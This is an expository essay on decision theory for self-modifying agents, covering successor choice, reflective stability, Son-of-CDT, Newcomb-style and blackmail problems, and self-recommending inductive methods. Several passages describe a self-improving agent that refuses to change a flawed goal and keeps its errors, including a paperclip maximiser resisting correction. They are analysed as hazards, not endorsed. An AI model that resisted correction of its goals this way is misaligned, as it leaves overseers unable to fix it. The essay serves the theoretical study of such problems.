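# Choosing how to self-improve with a possibly flawed decision rule

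## Choosing a successor with the rule one already has

Decision theorists and computer scientists use the term "self-modification" for an agent changing the procedure by which it makes choices. The agent may edit its own program, build a replacement, or resolve to decide differently from now on. Self-modification is attractive because it seems to need no outside improver. An agent that reasons well enough could find and fix flaws in its own reasoning, and the improved agent could then find more. But the agent has to judge every proposed fix with its current reasoning, which still has those flaws.

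A *decision rule* is the procedure that turns an agent's beliefs and preferences into a choice. "Buy whatever costs least" is a decision rule. A *successor* is any later agent whose design the present agent chooses, including the agent itself after a change. A shopping program that edits its own price comparison therefore has a successor, as does one that writes a new shopping program from scratch. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that face agents who are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between the two cases, because to such an agent its future self is one more piece of the environment. They compare choosing a successor to royal succession. A monarch can't write down exactly what the realm is for and wants an heir who can handle things the monarch never thought of, so it is hard to check in advance that the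 heir will serve the original purpose.

The *starting rule* is the decision rule in use before the first change. A *round* is one choice of a successor, and that successor then chooses in the next round.

### Comparing the candidates

The usual measure of an act is its *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces it with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He ignores that studying changes his odds. Suppose it raises his chance of passing from 50% to 90%, passing is worth 100, and the effort of studying subtracts 10. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, compared with 50 for not studying.

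An agent can rate candidate successors in the same way. For each candidate S it works out

EU(S) = Σ P(o if S takes over) × U(o),

adding up over the possible outcomes o, and it installs the candidate with the highest total. P stands for the present agent's probabilities and U for the present agent's preferences. The present agent also settles what "if" means. A candidate may think the world of itself, judging by its own rule, and none of that enters the sum.

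Decision theorists have argued over that "if" for decades. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) rates an act by what it would cause. The two usually agree, but they disagree when two players who think exactly alike sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A player who follows EDT treats her own cooperation as evidence that the other player is cooperating too, so she compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. A player who follows CDT reasons that her choice can't affect the other player's. If the other player cooperates with probability p, she expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from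 defecting, so she defects whatever p is.

Which of them has made a mistake? Many decision theorists side with the defector, even against a perfect copy; others answer that the two acts are bound to match, so cooperating is simply the better choice. Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this family, divides them in much the same way. (There is also *updateless decision theory*, UDT, whose user picks the response she would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.)

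### Trust without foresight

A decision rule has *reflective stability* when an agent using it does not prefer to switch to any other available rule. The standard example is an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. It rejects every other goal because it expects that an agent with another goal would make fewer paperclips. *Reflective stability*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, uses a stricter definition, which requires the agent to build *only* successors that think as it does. A satisficer, meaning an agent content with any result above some threshold, meets the first definition but not the second. It has no reason to prefer a change, but it will also approve a successor that maximises, since it expects the maximiser's results to exceed the threshold.

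*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the looser test to define trust. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify the other, it does not prefer to. A property *tiles* when it persists through successive rounds because each agent chooses to keep it in the next, as a tile repeats across a floor. Honesty tiles if an honest agent builds an honest successor that will do the same. Demski and colleagues add that a good property seldom tiles alone. An honest agent that is careless about checking its successors will sooner or later hand over to a dishonest one, so carefulness has to tile as well.

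Choosing a successor is hard because the agent generally can't foresee what each one would do. A club chess player who lets a stronger engine finish her game is in a similar position. She can't foresee its moves, since if she could, she would play as well as it does. She trusts it because she knows roughly how it searches for moves and how it has done against others. *Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about whether to trust a successor whose particular actions one can't predict. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make, but they had good grounds to believe that it was trying to win. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people trust their later selves in the same way, as when someone driving to a new city plans the route but leaves the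 footsteps to her later self.

A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, a page in the online reference work Arbital, asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its computations on paper. This is possible in principle, but it amounts to running Deep Blue very slowly. Predicting a successor this way would defeat the purpose of having one, which is to do thinking its maker can't do.

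So the agent has to approve a *design*. It judges the design by abstract features, and its opinion about which features make for good reasoning comes from the starting rule.

### Deciding how to decide

An agent that suspects its decision rule is flawed might try to work out the right way to choose a successor before choosing one. But it needs a method for working that out too, and the same doubt applies to that method. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that in daily life people stop after finitely many steps, and asks what would make stopping rational.

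Lipman (1991) gave the regress a mathematical form in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or f(1) dollars, and he knows the definition of f. Say f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. He has all the information he needs but still doesn't know which option is better. He could also try to compute f(1) first, but he may not know how hard the computation will be or whether his calculator can do it. So he must choose among ways of computing, and he might buy a book of algorithms to help him make that choice.

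Lipman begins with the set of actions, adds every procedure for settling the agent's doubts about them, then the agent's doubts about those procedures, then procedures for settling these doubts, and asks whether the expansion ever closes. For it to close there must be a fixed point: a set of options such that, if one lists all the agent's uncertainty about the set and then all his ways of resolving it, one gets the same set back. Counting up through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on does not in general get there. A procedure that investigates something at level 1, then at level 2, then at level 3, without end, belongs to no finite level, so it turns up as a new option only after all of them. Lipman proves that carrying the construction on past infinity does reach a fixed point, so long as there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. (The modeller does this climbing. The agent does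 not have to think an infinite series of thoughts before buying lunch.)

The regress closes, but this does not help an agent with a bad rule. At the fixed point the agent takes whichever option he perceives as best, and Lipman grants that this perception "may be seriously flawed". The theorem takes the agent's perceptions as given and does not explain where they came from. Lipman also notes that no procedure in the set can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

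Lipman wrote for economists who model people of limited rationality, and the paper doesn't discuss self-rewriting agents, but its lesson applies to them fairly directly. An agent that considers adopting a better way of choosing successors has to rank that option with its starting rule, as it does every other option. The same is true of asking someone wiser, because the agent has to choose whom to ask.

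### Five places for a flaw

Call a departure from some stated standard a *flaw*. The formula for expected utility doubles as a map of where one can sit.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, distinguish four kinds of imperfect agent. The first has a somewhat wrong utility function, and the second discounts the future at the wrong rate. For present purposes, both are mistakes about what to value, so they belong under *preferences*, the U in the formula. The third has a wrong picture of its environment, which is a flaw in its *beliefs*, the P. The fourth has the right goal and the right picture but doesn't always pick the option that scores highest, which is a flaw in the *selection of the best option*.

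A shopping program might keep buying items with high delivery charges even though its owner wants the smallest total bill. Its goal may be a low sticker price. It may instead aim for a low total but work from the false assumption that delivery is free. Or its goal and assumptions may be correct, but it stops halfway through a long list of offers.

The fourth place is the "if": *the way the agent imagines the results of its acts*. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with an agent that plays the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher, famously honest and able to predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then writes to the agent asking for $100 million, but only in two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains the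 whole scheme. An agent that follows EDT pays up, because paying is proof that there is no scandal and costs $100 million, while refusing is proof of a $150 million loss. But the payment does nothing about the scandal, which either happened or didn't. This agent wants the right thing, has sensible probabilities and correctly picks the option it rates highest. It has gone wrong in what it compares. (Soares and Fallenstein have a companion story in which the agent that follows CDT is the one who pays a blackmailer, so neither side gets to be smug.)

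Flaws of this kind can also keep an agent from getting the evidence that would reveal them. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, in which case many other things would go badly too, so it expects a terrible outcome from that path. Since it never takes the right-hand path, it never learns that the path is fine.

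The last place is *the test applied to successors*. An agent that can't foresee what a successor will do may not attempt the sum. It may instead rely on an *acceptance test*, a procedure such as a proof check or a benchmark that decides whether a proposed new version replaces the old one. For example, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs should accept only changes that carry proofs. Any such test produces a *measured score*, how good a version appears to be on the test, which may differ from the *true score*, how good the version really is by the intended standard. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with skill, but a coach who picks the tallest players should expect to be somewhat disappointed in them.

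The right remedy depends on where the flaw is. An invoice that includes a delivery charge will correct a shopping program's false belief that delivery is free, but it won't fix a program whose goal is a low sticker price. Until the invoice arrives, both programs make the same purchases.

### Wrong by whose standard?

An agent can fall short of its own goal, or it can serve that goal perfectly well while the goal falls short of what someone else, such as its owner, wanted. People confuse these two problems and so expect too much of reflective stability.

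Two programs shop for the same owner, who wants the smallest total bill. Program A minimises the sticker price. It chooses a $35 kettle with $12 delivery over a $40 kettle with free delivery, and the owner pays $47. If A is offered a replacement that counts delivery, it calculates that the replacement would have bought the $40 kettle. A compares only sticker prices, so it scores that choice as $5 worse and rejects the replacement, as it will every time. Program B minimises the total but rounds each total to the nearest dollar before comparing, so it sometimes pays up to a dollar too much. B can estimate that an exact version would save, say, $50 over a few hundred orders. That saving is large enough to show up even in B's rounded figures, so B switches. An inspector who trusted whichever program kept its own rule would choose A, even though A's rule is wrong and B's is nearly right.

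Judged by its own goal, A has no flaw. But a rule can also be stable and wrong by the agent's own standard. The agent that never turns right misses something it wants and sees no reason to change. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes the general hazard for any process that stops once it approves of itself, including a person revising her moral views until they are consistent. If the setup contains errors, the process is likely to stop in the wrong place.

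Demski and colleagues hold that an unstable decision theory, one that recommends switching to another, is "in some sense inconsistent", provided the situation is fair. That seems right. If agents written in C++ are fined and agents written in Python are not, a C++ agent will want to be rewritten because of the fine, not because its reasoning is flawed.

### Corrected, preserved or amplified

Over successive rounds of self-improvement, a flaw in any agent, from an idealised causal decision theorist to a present-day language model, can shrink, stay the same or grow. As a crude model, suppose that one number measures the size of the flaw and that each round multiplies it by r. If r is below 1, the flaw is gradually *corrected*. At r = 0.5, about a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. If r is exactly 1, the flaw is *preserved*. If r is above 1, the flaw is *amplified*, and at r = 1.5 it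 is about 58 times larger after ten rounds. The direction of change matters more than these figures, because real flaws needn't follow a constant ratio or fit into one number.

Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* makes a rough guess about which flaws a self-improving agent would fix and which it would keep. An agent that struggles with general relativity, loses at poker or crashes on seeing a picture of a dolphin will probably fix these flaws as it gets generally better, even if nobody aims at them. But an agent that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing will refuse to change that goal, for the same reason that Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone, refuses a pill that would make him want to. The page extends the point from goals to starting beliefs and decision rules. Paul Christiano replied there that designers don't have to get all these settings right at the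 start. They could build a system that defers to human judgment about them, using techniques they already need to make it defer to human values. Yudkowsky worried that this moves the unsolved problem into whatever part of the system models the humans.

Even whether successive versions of an agent get better or worse depends on the standard used to judge them. If the paperclip agent has a second flaw, clumsy planning, and rewrites itself for a few rounds, each version may plan better and make more paperclips. That corrects the flaw as judged by the agent's own goal, but each version is worse than the last for people who need the steel for something else.

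## A causal decision theorist rewrites itself before Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about making a choice that someone else has already predicted. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and guessed what she would do. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected her to take both. The player knows all of this. The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

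| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers call people who take only the opaque box one-boxers, and people who take both two-boxers. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of each group. One-boxers then take home 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Two-boxers take home 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that follows EDT compares these averages and takes one box. An agent that follows CDT reasons that the million is either in the opaque box or it isn't. If the probability that it is there is q, the opaque box is worth $1,000,000q and the two boxes together are worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. The agent takes both boxes because they are worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

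Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the causal view more intuitive. A psychologist who is very good at predicting you stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid a million dollars into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Refusing the bill now won't change whether he paid you the million.

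### When the predictor looks

Suppose the player is a computer program that follows CDT and can rewrite itself. At 10 a.m. it has one chance to install a successor, and at noon it will face the boxes. The predictor bases its prediction on a scan of the program's code.

Suppose the scan will take place at 11. The program considers two candidates, one that will take only the opaque box at noon and one that will take both. Installing the one-boxer before 11 will very probably cause the predictor to put the million in the box, because the scan will show a one-boxer. By the program's causal reasoning, the one-boxer is therefore worth $990,000 and the two-boxer $11,000. The program installs the one-boxer, and would pay up to $979,000 to do so.

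The program still favors two-boxing. It correctly predicts that its current decision rule would take both boxes at noon, so it prefers to have a different rule make the choice.

Suppose instead that the scan took place at 8. The predictor saw that the CDT program would get a chance to rewrite itself at 10, predicted which successor it would install and what that successor would do, and filled the box or left it empty accordingly. At 10 the program again uses q for the probability that the million is there. Nothing it installs now can change q. A one-boxing successor is worth $1,000,000q and a two-boxing successor is worth $1,000 more, so the program installs the two-boxer or stays as it is. Because the predictor usually foresees this, the program averages $11,000, while a program that installed a one-boxer in the same position would average $990,000. The CDT program can agree that programs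 that install one-boxers tend to get rich, but it denies that installing one would make it any richer.

Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern in the game between two identical players. Before anyone copies it, a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, because that raises its payoff from 1 to 2. After the copying it won't, because it treats the other copy's decision about rewriting as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same both times, but as time passes it holds more facts fixed when it imagines acting differently. CDT therefore recommends a rewrite that makes later versions of the agent hold fixed only the facts that were fixed at the moment of rewriting.

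Decision theorists call the rewritten agent Son-of-CDT. It behaves like *logical decision theory* (LDT) towards predictions that resulted from the rewrite, and like CDT towards older ones. LDT is a family of theories on which, according to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an agent should decide as though choosing the output of its decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm is running. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment at which the CDT agent wrote its successor's code as having "magical significance" to the successor. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the parent and inferred what the successor would be like.

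Any further agents that Son-of-CDT builds keep the same magic moment. So the first round of self-modification partly corrects the flaw, as measured by average winnings, and later rounds don't correct the rest.

The timing matters less if the program can't tell whether the scan has happened. Suppose there is a probability s that the scan is still to come, and the successor won't be able to tell either. Installing a one-boxer gains $979,000 if the scan is still to come and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so the one-boxer is the better choice whenever s is above 1 in 980. A CDT agent that is unsure about the timing can therefore win the million by installing a one-boxer, while one that knows the scan has already happened will two-box and can miss out on it.

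### Couldn't it just install a one-boxer?

A recurring objection in forum discussions of Son-of-CDT is that a CDT agent should instead build a successor that follows LDT with no cut-off date. A CDT agent is supposed to pick whatever causes the most of what it wants. Suppose it wants paperclips, and its successor will face a predictor who scanned the parent agent long ago. The LDT successor will typically leave with a million dollars and Son-of-CDT with a thousand. A million dollars buys more paperclips, and the agent can cause that outcome only by building the LDT successor.

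The objection relies on a reading of "bring about" that compares how agents fare on average when they build one successor or the other, which is the comparison an EDT agent would make. The CDT agent holds the contents of the old box fixed and considers what each successor would add. If the box is full, the LDT successor collects $1,000,000 and Son-of-CDT collects $1,001,000. If it is empty, the LDT successor collects nothing and Son-of-CDT collects $1,000. The CDT agent cares about paperclips as much as the objector supposes, so it wants the extra $1,000 and builds Son-of-CDT.

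The objection works in some similar cases. For example, the predictor might make a new prediction whenever a new program takes over, and refill the box to match. The handover would then cause the refill, so CDT would favour the one-boxer. But Son-of-CDT would take one box too, because the prediction that counts would come after the rewrite.

A causal decision theorist may also end up taking one box on an old scan because it has few successors to choose from. Suppose it expects two games, one with an old scan and one with a scan still to come, and can either stay as it is or install a successor that always takes one box. It calculates that this successor would lose $1,000 in the old-scan game and gain $979,000 in the other, so it switches. The old predictor will very probably have foreseen this and filled the old box as well. If Son-of-CDT is also available, the agent prefers it because it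 saves the $1,000. But adding this option makes the agent poorer, because its average winnings in the old-scan game fall from $990,000 to $11,000.

The forum objection doesn't overturn the result, but it shows how much the result assumes. A CDT agent builds Son-of-CDT when it can build any agent it likes and expects rewards to depend on what agents choose. If it expected large prizes for agents that pick options in alphabetical order, it would build an agent that picks that way.

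### Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this blind spot to take an agent's money. In their *counterfactual blackmail* problem, a wealthy program trades on the stock market. A researcher has obtained its source code, can predict its behavior perfectly, and has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the program at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the program will stop it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if certain that the program will pay.

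Once the virus is out, a CDT program pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can read this in the code and therefore releases the virus. A program that would refuse to pay never receives the demand and loses nothing.

If a CDT program has enough warning to rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it can protect itself. It installs a successor that refuses, because the rewrite causes the researcher to find a program that refuses. It would pay for the chance to do this. So far, the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an 11 o'clock scan.

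In *retro blackmail* the researcher already has the program's original source code. The program knows this, and it can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. To decide, the researcher works out what a copy started from the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself. Let p be the program's probability that the copy would turn itself into a refuser. In that case there is no virus, and the program loses nothing whatever it has done to itself. Otherwise the virus comes, and costs the program $150 million if it has become a refuser and $100 million if it hasn't. Its expected losses, in millions of dollars, are

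- if it becomes a refuser: 150 × (1 − p)
- if it stays as it is: 100 × (1 − p)

Staying as it is looks cheaper to the program unless p is exactly 1. If the program is certain that the copy would stay a payer, the difference in cost is $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it would give up $49 million to avoid the repair in that case.

But the copy runs the same code and faces the same choice, so it will choose the same way. If the program makes itself a refuser, so does the copy, and nobody gets blackmailed. If the program doesn't, neither does the copy, and the program loses $100 million. The formula is wrong because it varies the program's decision while holding p fixed.

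Rewriting earlier doesn't help. No rewrite changes what the original source code was, and from its first moment the program treats the behaviour of anything started from that code as outside its influence. So a CDT program can rewrite itself to become immune to ordinary counterfactual blackmail and still pay a researcher who holds an old backup of the original code. Soares and Fallenstein look to UDT for a remedy.

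Because the program's goal is to get money, losing it this way is a flaw by the program's own standard. Yet the program calculates that there is nothing to fix. Making a CDT program more intelligent wouldn't obviously change that, because the calculation contains no arithmetic error to catch.

### The evidential version

An agent that follows EDT considers the correlations that CDT ignores, which would seem to solve CDT's problem. But EDT has its own problem in the case of the rumoured scandal and the researcher's letter, which Soares and Fallenstein call *evidential blackmail*.

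Before any letter arrives, an agent that would pay expects to lose far more than one that would refuse. The payer gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and hands over $100 million. In the other 0.4% of cases, it gets no letter but loses $150 million to the scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. The refuser gets a letter only if there is a scandal, and its expected loss is 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Learning that it is a payer would therefore be very bad news for an EDT agent, so if asked in advance it would install a successor that refuses, even though it would pay if it already had the letter.

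Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a gentler case from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if told she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if told she will lose. She can expect to finish $7 down. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up. If the EDT agent could settle her bets before hearing any announcements, she would back the Yankees too.

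Rewriting helps both kinds of agent, but its limits differ. It doesn't help a CDT agent with predictions that the agent regards as already made. An EDT agent has no difficulty with an old prediction as long as it doesn't know what the prediction was, but rewriting can't undo the effect of information it already has. Meacham imagines an EDT agent that starts life knowing what is in Newcomb's boxes. Even if it could commit itself, it would take both boxes and end up poor.

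He doesn't think this counts against EDT the way Newcomb's problem counts against CDT. The CDT agent takes both boxes even though it expects one-boxers to get rich, whereas the EDT agent who has known all along that the opaque box is empty never expected to gain by leaving the $1,000.

### Several places to stop

Yudkowsky takes the CDT case to show that decision theories have several stable end points. An agent that starts with CDT and improves itself ends up with Son-of-CDT, not LDT. An agent that starts with LDT keeps it. Yudkowsky compares this to how agents keep their goals when they improve themselves.

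The claim seems right for CDT, though CDT may have more end points than the name Son-of-CDT suggests. If one of two identical CDT programs rewrites itself at 10:00 and the other at 11:00, they will permanently disagree about a scan made at 10:30.

How much the remaining weakness would harm the agent is less clear. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. He argues that an LDT agent could refuse anything less than $9.99 from the descendants of a CDT agent, and get it. The CDT agent designing a successor assumes that no design it chooses will change this refusal, so it builds a successor that gives in. Others in the forum debate have answered that the LDT agent would need to know the successor's ancestry, which the successor has good reason to hide. They have also asked how far back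 ancestry counts, since a causal decision theorist may well have written the LDT program. These replies limit the occasions for exploitation, but they don't give the CDT agent a reason to remove the weakness, and its successor would have to keep its past secret from everyone it bargains with.

### Making oneself irrational on purpose

Many causal decision theorists think that an agent's wish to be replaced does not show that its decision rule is wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can hold that it is rational for someone who expects Newcomb's problem to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational.

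*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives a good reason to think that this is coherent. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless the man opens the safe. The man thinks the robber will probably kill them all anyway, to get rid of the witnesses. He takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and soon he is telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. The man was rational to take the drug even though it makes him act irrationally, a combination Parfit calls "rational irrationality".

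The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if a disposition is good for you to have, then acting on it is rational. This would make the one-boxing successor's choice rational by the standards of the agent that built it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers by changing a detail of the robber example. Suppose the robber watched the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man no longer needs to act crazy to convince him. The man, still drugged, burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier has to call this rational too, since it comes from a useful disposition, and that conclusion is very hard to accept.

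Another of Parfit's cases is closer to blackmail. You share a desert island with someone who owns a bomb, always carries out his threats, and has made you his slave. You can't hide your character from him, so you turn yourself into a person who ignores threats, and he stops making them. One day he forgets that you've changed and threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. You ignore him, and you both die. Parfit says it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore that one. A CDT program that has rewritten itself to refuse blackmail runs the same small risk of meeting a blackmailer who miscalculates.

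Parfit also reports an argument from Shelly Kagan that applies to CDT. Suppose a theory of rationality recommends believing a rival theory. If the original theory is true, the rival is false, and if the original is false, its recommendation carries no weight. Either way, the recommendation can't support the rival. So the fact that a CDT agent would install a one-boxer is no evidence that one-boxing is rational, just as the man with the drug doesn't conclude that madness was the correct outlook. Parfit says in the earlier book that a theory that tells people to stop believing it has not thereby failed in its own terms.

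In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz denies that the successor chooses at all. *Binding* is making an irrevocable commitment to a future course of action. Schwarz grants that someone who knows about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should bind herself to take one box, if she can. On Schwarz's view, her later self is then an automaton carrying out a plan, and no rational agent ever decides to one-box. This fits a program hard-wired to take one box, but it fits Son-of-CDT less well, because Son-of-CDT still weighs its options and picks the best by the standard it has inherited.

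Schwarz also opposes binding oneself to one-box just in case. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon finds out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts a million in the opaque box only if you would take *both* boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but if the predictors are accurate, the one-boxer by disposition gets $1,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Someone who met each problem once would collect $1,001,000 in total as a one-boxer and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer. A commenter replied that such demons are rare, whereas people in ordinary life often offer trust to those they judge trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem. That seems right about ordinary life, but it makes the value of a one-boxing successor depend on what the world is like, as a CDT agent would agree.

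### Where binding runs out

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) give binding a larger part in their defence of standard decision theory, in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They study cases in which a series of sensible choices ends in disaster. In one that Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the others, taking one more piece never makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely many, so she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Although this story has no predictor, a CDT agent in Eve's place would want to be replaced by a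 successor that stops after, say, the hundredth piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues maintain that someone whose every choice is rational is "beyond rational reproach". Eve lacks the useful ability to bind herself, but that does not make her irrational.

Meacham replies that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem from the one she faces, because it contains more options, so the fact that she would do well in it doesn't justify what she does in this one. It would if every decision rule did badly without binding, but Meacham constructs one that doesn't. His *cohesive decision theory* recommends whatever act the agent would have bound herself to at the outset, given her initial beliefs and preferences, and it requires no special power of commitment. The theory has awkward results, however. It implies that an alcoholic who expects to drink if she goes to the bar should go,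 because the best overall plan is to go and stay sober.

An agent that can rewrite itself can bind itself, so it needs no excuse in many of these cases. Binding solves Satan's apple, ordinary counterfactual blackmail and the 11 o'clock scan. Meacham notes that it doesn't help in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor acts before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent with every power of commitment then takes both boxes and gets a thousand. Binding fails for the same reason in the 8 o'clock scan and retro blackmail. In these cases the causal decision theorist has to fall back on the older reply, given by Lewis and by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and rational people can't help that.

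Greene objects that the predictor rewards *predicted one-boxing*, whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad. He thinks the two sides are running different experiments. If only the act varies and everything else is held fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the agent's whole decision theory varies and the predictor can respond, the theories that recommend one box earn far more. Greene argues for judging rationality by the second experiment, because it is odd to treat being rational as a handicap.

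When a CDT agent chooses a successor, it can vary only the decision theory it will use from now on. It can't run the second experiment this way, because Greene's comparison varies the theory the agent has had since the beginning, which no agent can choose for itself.

The programmer writes the program's original source code, so she can see by causal reasoning alone that what she writes will determine what a blackmailer later finds in the backup. Even a programmer who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem therefore has reason to give her program a starting rule that refuses retro blackmail, unless the blackmailer made his prediction by studying her.

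## A learner that distrusts experience and still rates itself best

An agent can also misjudge what its experience shows. Suppose two forecasting programs watch a machine that prints a 1 or a 0 every second. So far it has printed 90 ones and 10 zeros, and each program must give the probability that the next digit will be a one.

The ordinary program uses Laplace's rule, which adds 1 to the number of ones and divides by the number of digits plus 2, giving 91/102, or about 0.89. The *counter-inductive* program applies the same formula to the number of zeros and gets 11/102, or about 0.11. The more often something has happened, the lower the probability this program assigns to its happening again. A roulette player who thinks black is due after a run of reds reasons similarly.

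This is consistent with the laws of probability. If the digits were slips drawn without replacement from an urn that started with 101 of each kind, the urn would now hold 11 ones and 91 zeros, and 11/102 would be the right probability that the next digit is a one. Yudkowsky makes this point with a smaller urn in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). The prediction you should make after a run of draws depends on what you believed about the urn before the first draw.

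### How each program expects to score

The *Brier score* penalises a forecast by the square of its error. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if a one comes up and 0.81 if a zero does, so lower scores are better. Suppose a program believes that the chance of a one is p. The penalty it expects for announcing q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. So any forecaster expects its own probability to score better than any other number it could announce.

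For the counter-inductive program, p is 11/102. It calculates an expected penalty of about 0.10 for itself and 0.71 for the ordinary program. The ordinary program likewise calculates about 0.10 for itself and 0.71 for the counter-inductive one. If ones keep appearing 90% of the time, the actual average penalties are about 0.72 for the counter-inductive program and 0.09 for the ordinary one.

The counter-inductive program's goal is to keep its penalties low, and its rule is flawed by that standard. Yet it will decline an offer to replace it with the ordinary program. Proposing a longer contest won't change that decision. After any possible run of digits, it would again prefer its own next forecast, so it expects to win over a thousand digits too.

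A different scoring rule can amplify the flaw. If the penalty is the absolute error, the program's expected penalty is 0.19 for announcing 11/102 but only 0.11 for announcing 0, so it would rewrite itself to rule out ones altogether.

### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis asks how anyone could choose a method for learning from evidence when estimating a method's accuracy already requires one. He compares this to a world where every consumer magazine also ranks the consumer magazines. A reader would already have to trust one of them to learn which one to trust.

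Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He argues that it would be unreasonable to adopt any other kind. If you trust a method that rates a rival above itself, you should switch to that rival, and keep switching until you reach a method that rates no rival above itself. But even an unreliable method can easily be immodest. Lewis borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

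Whether the condition rules out any methods depends on which methods one compares and how one measures accuracy. Lewis tests it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, spread evenly over the possible outcomes, and forecasts the resulting frequency. The ordinary program has λ = 2, because it adds an imaginary 1 and an imaginary 0. Lewis scores the methods by their average squared error on samples of a fixed size, and proves that on any given evidence exactly one method in the family is immodest.

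For 90 ones in 100 digits from a very long run, Lewis's equations make λ = 2 recommend a λ of about 0.62. That method recommends about 0.57, where the chain stops. The forecast for the next digit rises from 0.892 to 0.898, so taking the advice helps a little. (The ordinary program can prefer a rival here because Lewis's measure tests methods on other samples, without the hundred digits the program has already seen. On the next digit alone it still prefers itself.)

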